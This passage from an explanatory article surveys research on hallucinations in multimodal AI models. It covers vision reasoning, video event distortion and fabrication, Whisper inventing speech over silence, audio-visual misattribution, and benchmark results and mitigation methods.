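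*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) attributes many of these errors to "divergent thinking" within the reasoning, rather than to fading attention.

### When looking again helps

Several methods give the model the image again while it reasons. When Tian and colleagues did this four times, average accuracy rose by about 1.5 points. That could offset much of the late decline they had measured, but most of the perception errors remain. Sun and colleagues trained models to receive the image again partway through reasoning. Their models beat the previous best average on five mathematical tests by 3.4 points, though the new training data probably contributed too.

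Cropping and enlarging an image can recover detail that the encoder lost by shrinking it, as Qwen3.5's gains on V* suggest, but showing the same image again can't. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) lists other methods that mix visual information into the reasoning. *Remember-R1* (2026) instead rewards a model during training for continuing to use the image, so nothing needs to change when the model answers.

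Reasoning in words also helps some models recall facts about things they recognise. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports that when a model stopped producing its reasoning, it failed questions it had previously answered correctly. The harm was greater on reasoning tasks than on perception tasks.

Training a model to decide when to reason may preserve more of these benefits. *ThinkWise* (2026) sorted 200 errors from each model by type. With this training, the share of perception errors fell by 8.4 points, and the share of errors from reasoning that had drifted away from the image fell by 6.1. The shares of other reasoning errors and calculation errors rose by 5.9 and 8.5 points. When some kinds of error become rarer, the others make up a larger share of the total, so these increases don't mean that the model got worse at calculation.

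Checking the reasoning for false statements can catch some errors before they reach the answer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that reasoning without hallucinations almost always led to answers without them. But *Journey Before Destination* (2025) gives examples of correct answers that followed invented visual details, and of wrong answers that followed accurate ones. A correct answer therefore does not show that the steps before it were true, so a checker has to compare each visual claim with the picture.

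## What do sound and video add?

A video is a sequence of still images, usually with a soundtrack, so a model that takes video can make the same errors as one that takes photographs. It can also misreport how things change over time, or report a sound from something that is visible but silent.

### Two types of video hallucination

*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on video up to January 2026 and divides errors into two types. In "dynamic distortion", the video shows the people or events in question, but the model misrepresents how they develop or connect. In "content fabrication", nothing visible supports the model's claim.

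| Type | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic distortion | Wrong order, duration or number of events | Someone sits down, and the model reports that they stand up. |
| Dynamic distortion | Mixed-up people or scenes | The model treats two people in different scenes as one person. |
| Content fabrication | Events that usually go with an object or setting | The model reports that a watermelon breaks when shot, though it stays intact. |
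| Content fabrication | Sound overriding the picture | The model describes a neutral face as excited because the voice is upbeat. |

The type of hallucination depends on what the video shows. If a model reports that someone is standing up, the error is a distortion when the person is actually sitting down and a fabrication when they don't move at all.

The type of error doesn't identify its cause, as with errors about still images. Models often receive only a sample of a video's frames, so a movement may fall between two of them. A viewer of the whole video would then call an error about that movement a distortion, although the model had to guess, as it does in a fabrication.

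Huang and colleagues blame distortion mainly on modality-specific errors, which arise because encoders are designed for still images and adapters lose information about motion when they merge the features of many frames. In long videos, models also lose track of earlier scenes. They argue that fabrication happens when the model makes too little use of the picture and answers from the language prior or the soundtrack instead.

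Of the 19 benchmarks in the survey, eight test whether models get order, duration or number right, but only three test whether they mix up people or scenes, and only three test how they handle conflicts between sound and picture. The best reported scores range from 37.8% for Gemini 1.5 on VideoHallucer to 91.9% for GPT-4o on EventHallusion. Both models date from 2024. The scores don't show which errors are most common, because the tests differ too much in format.

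### Events that fall between frames

When Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, tested GPT-4o, they gave it ten evenly spaced frames from each video. For a one-minute video, that is one frame every six seconds. If frames are $\Delta$ seconds apart and an event lasting $d$ seconds happens at a random moment, then

$$P(\text{at least one frame}) = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{\Delta}\right), \qquad P(\text{at least two frames}) = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{d}{\Delta}-1\right)\right)$$

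Suppose a model sees one frame of a video every six seconds, and a block of ice takes three seconds to break off the Perito Moreno Glacier and hit the water. The fall has a 50% chance of appearing in a frame, and it can't appear in more than one. If no frame shows it, the model may leave it out, or infer it from the waves in the next frame. The model may also report a fall that never happened, because people often film glaciers hoping to catch one.

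A single frame is often not enough to tell what is happening. A picture of someone halfway out of a chair doesn't show whether they are sitting down or getting up. Two frames would show which, but only if the model preserves their order. An adapter that averages the features of two frames, $z_1$ and $z_2$, loses the order, because $(z_1+z_2)/2$ is the same whether the video runs forwards or backwards. Some newer methods attach times to the frames, which keeps the order but can't restore an event that no frame shows.

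GPT-4o's results fit this account only in part. In one set of yes/no questions, it correctly confirmed 97% of the objects that were present but only 78% of the events. It also correctly denied 97% of the absent events, so the missing information mostly led to omissions. In another set, the videos contradicted common sense, for example by showing fish flying through the air, and the questions whose correct answer was "no" described the usual situation. GPT-4o wrongly accepted 23% of the usual events and 9% of the usual objects or properties. So it did fill in absent events, mainly when they were what would usually happen.

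### Sentences written over silence

Models that take sound usually have the same design as LLaVA. The audio encoder processes patches of a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, much as a vision encoder processes patches of an image (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, 2026).

The clearest cases of invented speech come from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, which encodes a recording and then writes the transcript token by token. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these, 38% were harmful, for instance by describing violence or implying a false authority.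 The errors were more common for speakers who paused for longer, and long pauses are a symptom of aphasia.

If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper large-v3 wrote something for 40.3% of such recordings in an earlier experiment. Typical examples were fillers, repeated acknowledgements and phrases from subtitles, which suggests that Whisper had learned them from subtitled videos. It also wrote applause markers and spelled-out animal noises. Some of these may have described the sound correctly, so 40.3% could overstate how often it invented text.

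Noise can also spoil the transcript of clear speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech, producing 416,000 test files. The researchers chose this arrangement because it had triggered many hallucinations in earlier tests.

Whisper's invented sentences can't be inherited from an already trained language model, because OpenAI didn't build Whisper on one. It trained Whisper on recordings with transcripts. As with native multimodal models, learning to predict text alongside another input seems to be enough to cause hallucination. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that adjusting certain attention heads removed over 80% of the inventions on recordings without speech and left speech recognition accuracy intact. The fault may therefore lie in a small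 part of the network.

Sound can also confuse a model about who is giving it instructions. *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs* (2025) describes a model that had to identify the event in a video. Someone was talking on the soundtrack, and the model replied, "OK, how can I help you?"

### The splash that was not on the soundtrack

A model that takes both sound and video can report a sound because the video suggests it, or a sight because the sound suggests it. *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a video in which a man stands in front of a boat and talks to the camera. The model reported that he was showing how to use a fish finder, and that "the occasional splash of a fish jumping out of the water" could be heard. Neither was in the video, and the model apparently inferred both from the boat.

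Leng and colleagues built their benchmark to study such errors and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Each of its 1,200 samples contains video, sound or both, and comes with one yes/no question about something present and one about something absent. The researchers propose that models hallucinate for two reasons. They rely too heavily on a single source, which can be the picture, the sound or what they learned from language, and they learn false links between things that often appear together in their training data.

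Each cause has three categories of 200 samples. The table shows how often two models tested in 2024 correctly denied the absent thing.

| What may mislead the model | Example | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) | VideoLLaMA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on language | Shoes are on someone's fingers, not their feet. | 61.5 | 43.0 |
| Reliance on the picture | A hammer is visible but makes no sound. | 34.0 | 75.5 |
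| Reliance on the sound | There is thunder but no visible lightning. | 82.0 | 90.0 |
| Link between sights and words | There is a person but no phone. | 90.5 | 86.0 |
| Link between sounds and words | A dog whimpers but doesn't bark. | 14.5 | 94.0 |
| Link between sights and sounds | Birds are singing but there is no tree. | 67.0 | 98.0 |

VideoLLaMA2 did better mostly because it answered "no" more readily. It confirmed only 71.7% of the things that were present, compared with 87.1% for Gemini.

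To measure how strongly two things are linked, Leng and colleagues counted the training captions that mention them. If $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the sets of captions that mention each one, the score for the pair is

$$\frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i| + |S_j|}$$

A pair's score is 0 if no caption mentions both items and 0.5 if every caption that mentions one also mentions the other. In three open models, hallucinated answers tended to involve pairs with higher scores.

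A link between sights and sounds can cause a model to misreport a video's soundtrack, an error a text-only model can't make. The association may still come from text. Boats and splashes appear together in novels as well as in captioned videos, so the caption counts can't show where a model learned to connect them.

The researchers also compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision with backbones of different sizes. Increasing the size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters raised the model's score for resisting language-based expectations from 55.0% to 75.5%. Its score for resisting links between sights and words rose only from 91.5% to 93.5%. They conclude that such links come from the training data, but the second score was already so high that it had little room to improve.

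The two causes also overlap. A model that reports a hammering sound because a hammer is visible relies too much on the picture, but it also uses a learned link between hammers and that sound.

### Does the picture drown out the sound?

Gemini 1.5 Pro may have scored low on the silent hammer and similar cases because it answered "yes" to most questions about sound, rather than because the picture misled it. It did even worse on recordings without any picture, where it denied only 14.5% of the absent sounds. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) raise a related objection to such tests in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*. Picture and sound usually carry unequal amounts of information, so a model that follows the picture may be using the better evidence.

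Altering the inputs shows more clearly where an error comes from. When Leng and colleagues blurred the video with the hammer, the model became less likely to report hammering. When they blurred the video of shoes on fingers, it became more likely to report shoes on feet. Blurring therefore weakens an error that comes from the picture and strengthens one that comes from language, although the researchers show only one example of each.

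Selvakumar and colleagues used 500 videos, half of them with a soundtrack from a different video. They prompted Qwen2.5-Omni 3B to describe the images and sound, and used a language model to grade the descriptions. The score for sound was 60% on the ordinary videos and 23% on the altered ones. In one altered video, a helicopter flew over a city while the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child speaking. The model described the sound of the helicopter as "clear and distinct", although the soundtrack did not include it.

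The information about the real sounds had reached the backbone. When the researchers translated the internal features at the audio positions into words, the words matched the real sounds with a score of 61.4%. This test is more lenient than writing a description, because a correct word at any position can count. But when the researchers stopped the model from attending to the video in its later layers while it described the sound, its score on the altered videos rose by about half, nearly to its level on ordinary videos. This is good evidence that the picture had been suppressing the sound.

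Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the model inherited this bias from a vision-language model. They gave Qwen2.5-VL the same videos without sound, along with the words Qwen2.5-Omni had already written. For 85% of the words about sounds, the word Qwen2.5-Omni chose was among Qwen2.5-VL's top three choices. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Qwen2.5-Omni heard the original soundtrack for half of the videos. Both models could therefore correctly arrive at "helicopter", one from the sound and the other from the picture. The two models also share the language model Qwen2.5, which could account for some of the similarity.

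Other tests disagree about which input misleads models more. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) also found that the picture dominated when an object was visible but silent. Chung and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Omni 7B got 64.5% right on Leng and colleagues' benchmark when the picture could mislead it and 72.3% when the sound could. *OMNIDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the same benchmark and found the reverse, with scores averaging 75.8% and 66.0% respectively.

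### Teaching a model to keep them apart

In a 2026 AAAI paper, Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to overly strong expectations from text and to training that usually connects video with text and sound with text, but not video with its own sound. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-Omni reported people talking when the soundtrack contained only a bus engine and a horn.

They trained the model to prefer answers written with a description of the soundtrack over answers written without one. They also trained it to be less confident in a correct answer when they added noise to the video or the sound. The table shows the effect on AVHBench, another set of yes/no questions. As with POPE, the share of absent things that the model said were absent can be calculated from its published accuracy.

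| Question | Absent things denied (%) | Present things confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is something visible? (the sound may mislead) | 59.7 → 90.1 | 88.6 → 78.7 |
| Is something audible? (the picture may mislead) | 36.4 → 60.1 | 98.8 → 94.9 |

The model hallucinated much less but also missed more of what was there, especially in the picture. Part of the gain therefore came from answering "no" more often, though overall accuracy still rose by about 10 points on both kinds of question.

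Training on only one input could make a model worse at resisting false links between sights and sounds. When Chen and colleagues used only noisy video to encourage attention to the picture, the model's score for resisting such links fell from 90.5% to 66.0%. With both inputs, the score rose to 94.5%.

Chung and colleagues' method applies contrastive decoding, which subtracts the model's prior, to both video and sound, and needs no training. The model first estimates whether the question requires video, sound or both, and the method weights the subtractions accordingly. This raised VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on Leng and colleagues' benchmark from 73.5% to 81.3%. Equal weights raised it to 79.4%, so most of the improvement did not depend on estimating which input mattered.

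### Which errors recur?

*OmniHallu* compares images, video and sound using the same four types of error: object, attribute, relation and event. Its 10,000 examples cover six tasks, three that describe an image, video or sound in text and three that generate one from text. It measures how well a system of several models detects false claims, not how often models make them. The first two score columns are F1 scores, averaged over false and true claims. The last is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the human annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than by chance.

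| Kind of data | Describing it in text | Generating it from text | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 83.0 | 81.8 | 0.89 |
| Video | 77.1 | 75.6 | 0.86 |
| Sound | 74.1 | 73.4 | 0.83 |

Errors about sound were the hardest to detect, at least partly because the models that checked sound were much smaller than those that checked images. Sound may also be somewhat harder to judge, since the human annotators, who didn't depend on these models, agreed least about it.

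For every kind of data, the system detected errors in objects best, followed by errors in attributes, events and relations. With images, its remaining mistakes were mostly missed objects that were small or partly hidden. With video, it got the order or causes of events wrong, and with sound, it had trouble separating overlapping sources.

With every kind of input, models add absent things that usually go with a scene, such as a fork in a photograph, cooking in a video of a kitchen or a bark in a recording of a dog. They also invent content when there is nothing to describe, as when a photograph is missing or a recording is silent. We would expect a language model to pass on these errors, but Whisper shows that a system can acquire them without being built on an existing language model.

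Errors about order, duration and repetition need an input that unfolds over time, so they affect video and sound but not a single photograph. Mistaking noise for speech happens only with sound. No error seems to be unique to still images, since every frame of a video is one. Falsely reporting the sound of a splash because there is a boat in the picture requires a model that takes both sound and images, even if the association between boats and splashes comes from its language model.
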